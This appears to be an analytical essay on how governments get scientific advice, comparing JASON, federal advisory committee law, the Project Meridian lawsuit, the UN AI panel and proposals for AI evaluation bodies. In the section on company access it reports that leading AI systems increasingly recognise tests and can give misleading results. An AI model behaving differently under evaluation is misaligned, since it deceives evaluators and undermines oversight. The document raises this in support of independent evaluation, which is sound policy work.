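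The Pentagon's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board works under these rules. The department created it in January 2026 by merging the Defense Science Board, founded in the 1950s, with the Defense Innovation Board, which had brought in advisers from the technology industry since 2016. The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, filed on 25 February, allows up to 40 unpaid members and puts the annual cost at about $7.1 million, close to JASON's. The board may work only on tasks that the department's leaders assign in writing. A federal official must call or approve every meeting, approve the agenda and stay throughout. Subcommittees must bring their advice to the full board, normally at an open meeting, and cannot report directly to the department.

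These rules make the board easier to observe than JASON, but they don't make it more independent. The research office reviews candidates in consultation with the department's liaison to the White House. The secretary or deputy secretary then appoints members for terms of one to four years and renews the appointments annually. An administration that disliked a member's advice could decline to renew the appointment.

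JASON very probably falls outside FACA because the government reaches it through a contractor. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a panel that a contractor had assembled to review a paper on benzene for the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had suggested possible members, but the contractor selected the members and ran the panel. The court ruled that the agency had neither established the panel nor "utilized" it, a word that courts read as requiring actual management or control. Federal regulations similarly exclude groups that contractors create and the government does not control. JASON has a stronger claim to the exclusion than the benzene panel did, since it chooses its own members. Its sponsors help to shape the questions and own the reports, but buying a study in this way does not amount to managing the people who write it.

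There is a reasonable case for leaving JASON outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act would give a federal official power over JASON's agenda, which would weaken the independence that sponsors pay for. Its requirement for balanced membership would also have given DARPA a respectable argument for the three candidates it wanted JASON to admit in 2002. But leaving JASON outside the Act means that outsiders cannot see who advises the government, on what subjects, or what interests the advisers have.

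In a 1997 compromise, Congress exempted the National Academies' committees from most of FACA but required the Academies to publish the names of proposed members, invite comments on them, disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest and release final reports, with exceptions for protected information. The Academies still choose the members. A similar rule for JASON's unclassified work would have made the crop report public without giving the Agriculture Department any say over who wrote it.

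### The case against the AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. It held no open meetings in its first year, according to *FOIA Cases* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In September 2019, EPIC asked for records and access to meetings, and it sued two weeks later after receiving only an acknowledgement.

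The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to answer FOIA requests. It lost in December 2019. It then argued that, because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this too, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god who looks both backward and forward, because FOIA covers documents that already exist and FACA covers future meetings and records. He found that Congress had made the commission subject to both laws.

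Because of the ruling, the commission held its first public plenary meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks later (EPIC 2020), and had to publish its records regularly. The parties settled a year after that. According to EPIC (2021), much of the commission's work had already taken place in secret. The public could watch only about the last eight months before the final report was due in March 2021.

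The case has little direct bearing on JASON because nobody could claim that a contractor had created the commission, which Congress had established by law as part of the executive branch.

### Project Meridian

The contractor question is now before the same court. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies that the military will need. Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich lead the study under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. MITRE manages it and will write the final report. In *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out that Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's weapons company, Anduril, could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

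The watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO sued the department on 2 November. They argue that Meridian is an advisory committee without a charter, public notice or balanced membership, and that it had already met at least twice. CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026) adds that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the outcome. The groups want the department to make Meridian comply with FACA or dissolve it.

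Before the suit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), which summarises the exchange, says the department did not explain whether Musk and Luckey were temporary government employees or contractors, and reports finding no public reply to the suit as of 3 November. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO rejected the idea that Meridian was a "contractor-like service", saying that Hegseth's memo did not describe the work that way.

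On the public facts, the plaintiffs have the better argument about who established the group. Hegseth commissioned the study and set its deadline, one of his officials oversees it, and the Pentagon announced its leaders. In *Byrd*, by contrast, the contractor chose the panel. The Pentagon's best reply is that the leaders only contribute ideas to a study that MITRE controls. That would be persuasive if MITRE could show that it selected the other members and is free to reject what Musk and Luckey propose.

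The government may also try to end the case before a judge reaches that question. In 2025 it faced FACA suits over the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Musk. It argued that the law gives private groups no right to sue, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a committee with fixed members who gave advice as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The membership argument would be harder to make about Meridian, which has named leaders and a single report to deliver.

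JASON has a stake in the result because MITRE has managed it too, under a contract with the same Pentagon research office that Michael runs. A narrow ruling against Meridian, based on Hegseth's role in creating it, would not affect JASON. A ruling that any panel becomes an advisory committee when an agency sets its questions and receives its report could apply to JASON and many other panels. A win for the Pentagon would also have a drawback, because it would let officials choose advisers with large financial interests and avoid FACA by hiring a contractor to manage the panel.

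The court may not decide in time to affect the study. Meridian's findings are due on 28 January 2027, less than three months after the watchdog groups sued, whereas EPIC waited more than eight months for its FACA ruling.

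## Newer panels and proposals for AI advice

### British versions of JASON

JASON's success in its first five years prompted American allies to try to copy it. According to Balkus in Palladium, Britain spent years on the attempt with help from JASON's leaders, but British physicists did not want to join. Balkus blames a European disdain for applied science, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with British physicists' work on radar and the atomic bomb twenty years earlier. His figures suggest that money mattered too. In 1964 the Pentagon supplied more than a fifth of Caltech's budget and gave MIT twelve times as much as it gave Caltech. Many American physicists who advised the Pentagon in the summer worked for the rest of the year at universities that depended on its funding.

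By 2009 Britain could find academics willing to join a group similar to JASON. *UK sets up defense advisory group* (Physics Today, 2009) reports that the chief scientific advisers of the government and the defence ministry recruited 11 of them. They asked the group to find better ways of detecting radiation at ports, to prevent terrorism and the smuggling of nuclear material. Two years later Finkbeiner counted Britain's Blackett Group, probably the same body, among JASON's closest equivalents, along with an information science group that advises DARPA. The sponsors of these two groups had created them and helped choose their members, who usually left after a few years. By contrast, JASON's own steering committee decides who joins, according to *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in SNAC, a catalogue of archives.

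No prominent proposal for AI advice appears to name JASON as its model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommended a commission of experts like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, draws on the examples of the RAND Corporation's early work on nuclear strategy and the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico. Murray Gell-Mann, who worked on JASON's electronic barrier for Vietnam, helped to found the Santa Fe Institute in 1984.

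### Panels that review published evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its 40 members (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*), and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They first met in March and had produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) by July, somewhat faster than a JASON study. In that time they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

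The panel worked quickly partly because its mandate is to synthesise existing research rather than do its own. Its tone differs greatly from the 2017 JASON study, which dismissed fears of an existential threat. The UN panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

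The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They decided what went into the report, and the UN staff who helped draft it answered to them on its substance. The panel's funding is less secure, because it relies on donors who can stop giving without explaining themselves to the General Assembly. The panel's secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work.

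The panel also reported that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Its members have much the same problem, because their mandate gives them no right to examine a company's models. The problem is growing because leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and published research will tend to cover those models least.

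#### The Oxford proposal

Before the UN settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested giving governments a larger role. Their plan, written at Oxford in April 2025, had three layers:

- a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, to approve the experts and the annual report;
- a committee of 15 to 20 experts to write that report;
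- four working groups, on capabilities and risks, on economic and social impacts, on access to AI, and on sustainable development.

The UN did not create the proposed council. Under the proposal, any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the report, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 of the 40. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved, and that voting would be faster than the consensus the IPCC requires. A two-thirds rule would stop one country from blocking a report, but it would also let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding over the scientists' objections, and a reader could not easily tell which sentences had been kept for their scientific merit. The footnotes alone would have let governments express dissent with less damage to the report's credibility.

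The Oxford plan was stricter than the UN about industry ties. Its expert committee excluded anyone who currently worked for a company or government or received significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could serve. The UN's draft resolution of March 2025 called only for experts to disclose their interests. The resulting panel includes Silvio Savarese, who has been chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral, who has directed research at Google DeepMind. Such members probably know things about AI development that academics do not. However, the panel's preliminary report lists members' countries but not their employers, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out who might have an interest in its conclusions.

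#### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* predates the UN panel. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and an interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025. For the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, so governments comment on the science but do not vote on it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and both bodies say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a risk may arrive too late to act on. Because the two bodies share a chair, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between panels with no members in common.

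#### Rapid consultations by the National Academies

The National Academies have tried to speed up their advice with rapid expert consultations, in which a few specialists answer an urgent question from existing evidence. They used the format in 2020 to answer White House questions about the coronavirus, sometimes within days, and have since extended it to AI and cybersecurity. The Academies control who takes part, as they do for longer studies. But these consultations leave no time for new research, so they suit questions on which good evidence is already public.

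### Fourteen scholars and an endowment

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks more summaries will not help much. Writing in a personal capacity, he points out that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, yet the International AI Safety Report could not assess whether they reduced risk because nobody had done the research. He also objects that groups use "AI safety" to mean at least four different things, so officials and researchers misunderstand one another.

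Wallsten models his proposal on RAND in the late 1940s and 1950s, when its analysts helped develop ideas such as second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) and crisis stability. He proposes about fourteen resident scholars and a large visiting programme, costing about $12 million a year. They would model competition between AI developers, write scenarios for regulators, investigate governance failures and assess each year whether the companies' safety frameworks constrain them. The scholars would choose their own research and preferably work far from Washington or Brussels.

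An endowment of $250 million would pay for the institute. Wallsten suggests that AI companies provide much of the money through an irrevocable trust that gives donors no board seats or veto. The institute would be better protected than JASON, because no official could end it by letting a contract lapse. The payout would be 4.8% a year, which is ambitious but not absurd for a permanent institute.

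The proposal is weakest at the start. Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would make a small founding commitment, and the board would then hire a director and the first four or five scholars. Fundraising for the endowment would continue during the first two years, so the institute would be asking companies it was supposed to study for money while making the appointments that would shape it for a decade. Wallsten cites research showing that founders' influence is strongest when an institution is created. Raising the whole endowment first would be safer, but he wants early work to show donors that the idea is worth funding, as the Santa Fe Institute's founders did with a summer workshop.

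He does not want the scholars to have access to company models or training data. To develop their theories of deterrence, he writes, Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter needed to know how destructive nuclear weapons were, how quickly they could arrive and what each side wanted, but they did not need enriched uranium. Scholars without access would also not depend on the goodwill of companies, and he thinks such dependence pushes research bodies towards bland consensus.

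This works for some of the proposed research. Building a model of how companies race one another requires no secret data, though testing it might. But RAND's strategists had access to secret data, and Wohlstetter's study of the vulnerability of American bomber bases relied on classified information from the Air Force. Two of the institute's promised products would need similar access. To find out whether a safety framework constrained a company, the scholars would have to know which releases the company delayed and which warnings its managers overruled. To investigate a serious failure, they would need internal records. They would not need a model's weights for either product, but they would need information that companies can refuse to share.

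Wallsten also acknowledges that existing methods from aviation or arms control might be good enough, that several smaller bodies might work better than one, and that AI might not present a problem definite enough for this kind of theory. He answers that $12 million a year is a small price if the institute proves unnecessary, and that the lack of a theory could cost far more. He proposes that the founders redesign or close the institute if its work has not informed one decision by a government or company after five years. JASON, which does not formally track what happens to its studies, could use such a test. But an official with a question about a model due for release next month would need an answer much sooner than five years.

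### Testing inside government

A government can get faster answers by employing its own testers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, whose budget Wallsten puts at $10 million, less than he would spend on scholars who do not test models. Britain gave its own institute £100 million.

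Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the American one CAISI that June. Wallsten counts both institutes as failures and writes that the American one moved from "safety to deregulation" in less than two years. He overstates the change, because CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. But a cabinet secretary could change the office's name and priorities without asking anyone outside the government, and the next secretary could do the same.

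Staffing is another constraint. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), even expedited government hiring routinely takes three to six months, about as long as JASON needs for a study. Officials can bring in temporary experts, but the law bars these experts from doing work that regular employees already do. Private companies also pay far more than the government. A crisis may require security clearances that only US citizens can obtain, which rules out much of the AI workforce. JASON avoids some of this delay by keeping a group of cleared scientists ready between studies.

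Some proposals would expand the government's role well beyond adding staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to screen the most advanced models for cyberattack and weapons-development capabilities before release, and to deny government contracts to companies whose models fail, GDN Online reported. At the time, the White House was considering what to do about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier. CAISI would be a logical choice to conduct these reviews, but an office with $10 million a year probably could not examine every large developer's models in time.

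Screening would turn CAISI from an adviser, which reports test results and leaves decisions to officials, into a tester whose verdicts decide who may bid for government work. Bidders would then lobby it, and agencies impatient to use a model might too. The test results would still be valuable, but the government would have more reason to want an outside opinion on them.

### Access to company information

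When JASON studied a missile or a warhead, the government generally held the secret information and could show it to anyone with a clearance. Much of the best evidence about advanced AI, however, belongs to companies. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards failed, and a government clearance does not entitle anyone to see that information.

If an outside panel relies on whatever access a company offers, the company can withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. If the panel instead recruits people who work in the industry, readers may reasonably doubt its judgment of their employers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI's predecessor that gave government testers access to major new models before and after release, but this access depended on the companies' consent.

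The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts, whom the European Commission selects and who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can alert the Commission to a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at European level, and can ask it to demand information from the developer. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself, with panel members as evaluators, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the draft rules for the panel in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) but wanted several of them strengthened. The Act limits the panel by giving these powers to the Commission, so the experts can see confidential information only if officials agree to ask for it.

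Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Evaluators on site could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it shortly before release. The United Nations panel reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results. An evaluator who can see only the finished model may not notice when this happens.

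Embedded evaluators could also become too friendly with their hosts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at American power plants, and it rotates them out after at most seven years for this reason. Its inspectors also have the advantage of working for a regulator. If an AI company paid its evaluators, chose them or could veto what they published, they would be closer to consultants. Amodei's proposal is more credible as law than as a voluntary offer, because a law could settle those points before any disagreement arose.

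Disclosure and recusal are simpler ways to handle conflicts of interest. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20, and set up a separate industry council to meet the experts at least three times a year. They hoped that regular meetings would encourage companies to share what they know. A member from industry could explain common training methods to colleagues and leave the room when they discussed the member's own employer. This would protect the panel from bias, but the member would miss the questions they knew most about, and the panel would still need evidence about that company from another source.

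Legal access is most likely to produce that evidence, provided the experts can start a request themselves and publish at least their conclusions. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker. Companies will also try to have embarrassing findings treated as secret, much as the Agriculture Department kept JASON's crop report from the public. Someone other than the company would therefore need to decide what can be withheld.

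### The bodies compared

| Body | Who picks the members | Who pays | What they may see | Who controls the report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | JASON's steering committee | Agencies, study by study | Classified material that sponsors share | The sponsor | About six months |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints | Donors, including three governments and a private fund | Existing research | The panel | Yearly, with shorter briefs between |
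| Wallsten's proposed institute | A founding board and its director | An endowment, largely from AI companies | Public information; no models or training data | The institute | Yearly assessments; a decade or more for new theory |
| CAISI | The government hires staff | Congress | Models that companies agree to share | The government | Can test before release |
| National Academies | The Academies | Mostly the agencies that ask | Mainly unclassified material | The Academies | Often years; days or weeks for rapid consultations |
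| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Mainly the British government | Existing research | The chair | About yearly |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Mainly the European Commission | Company information, if the Commission requests it | The panel advises; the Commission decides what to do | Alerts at any time |
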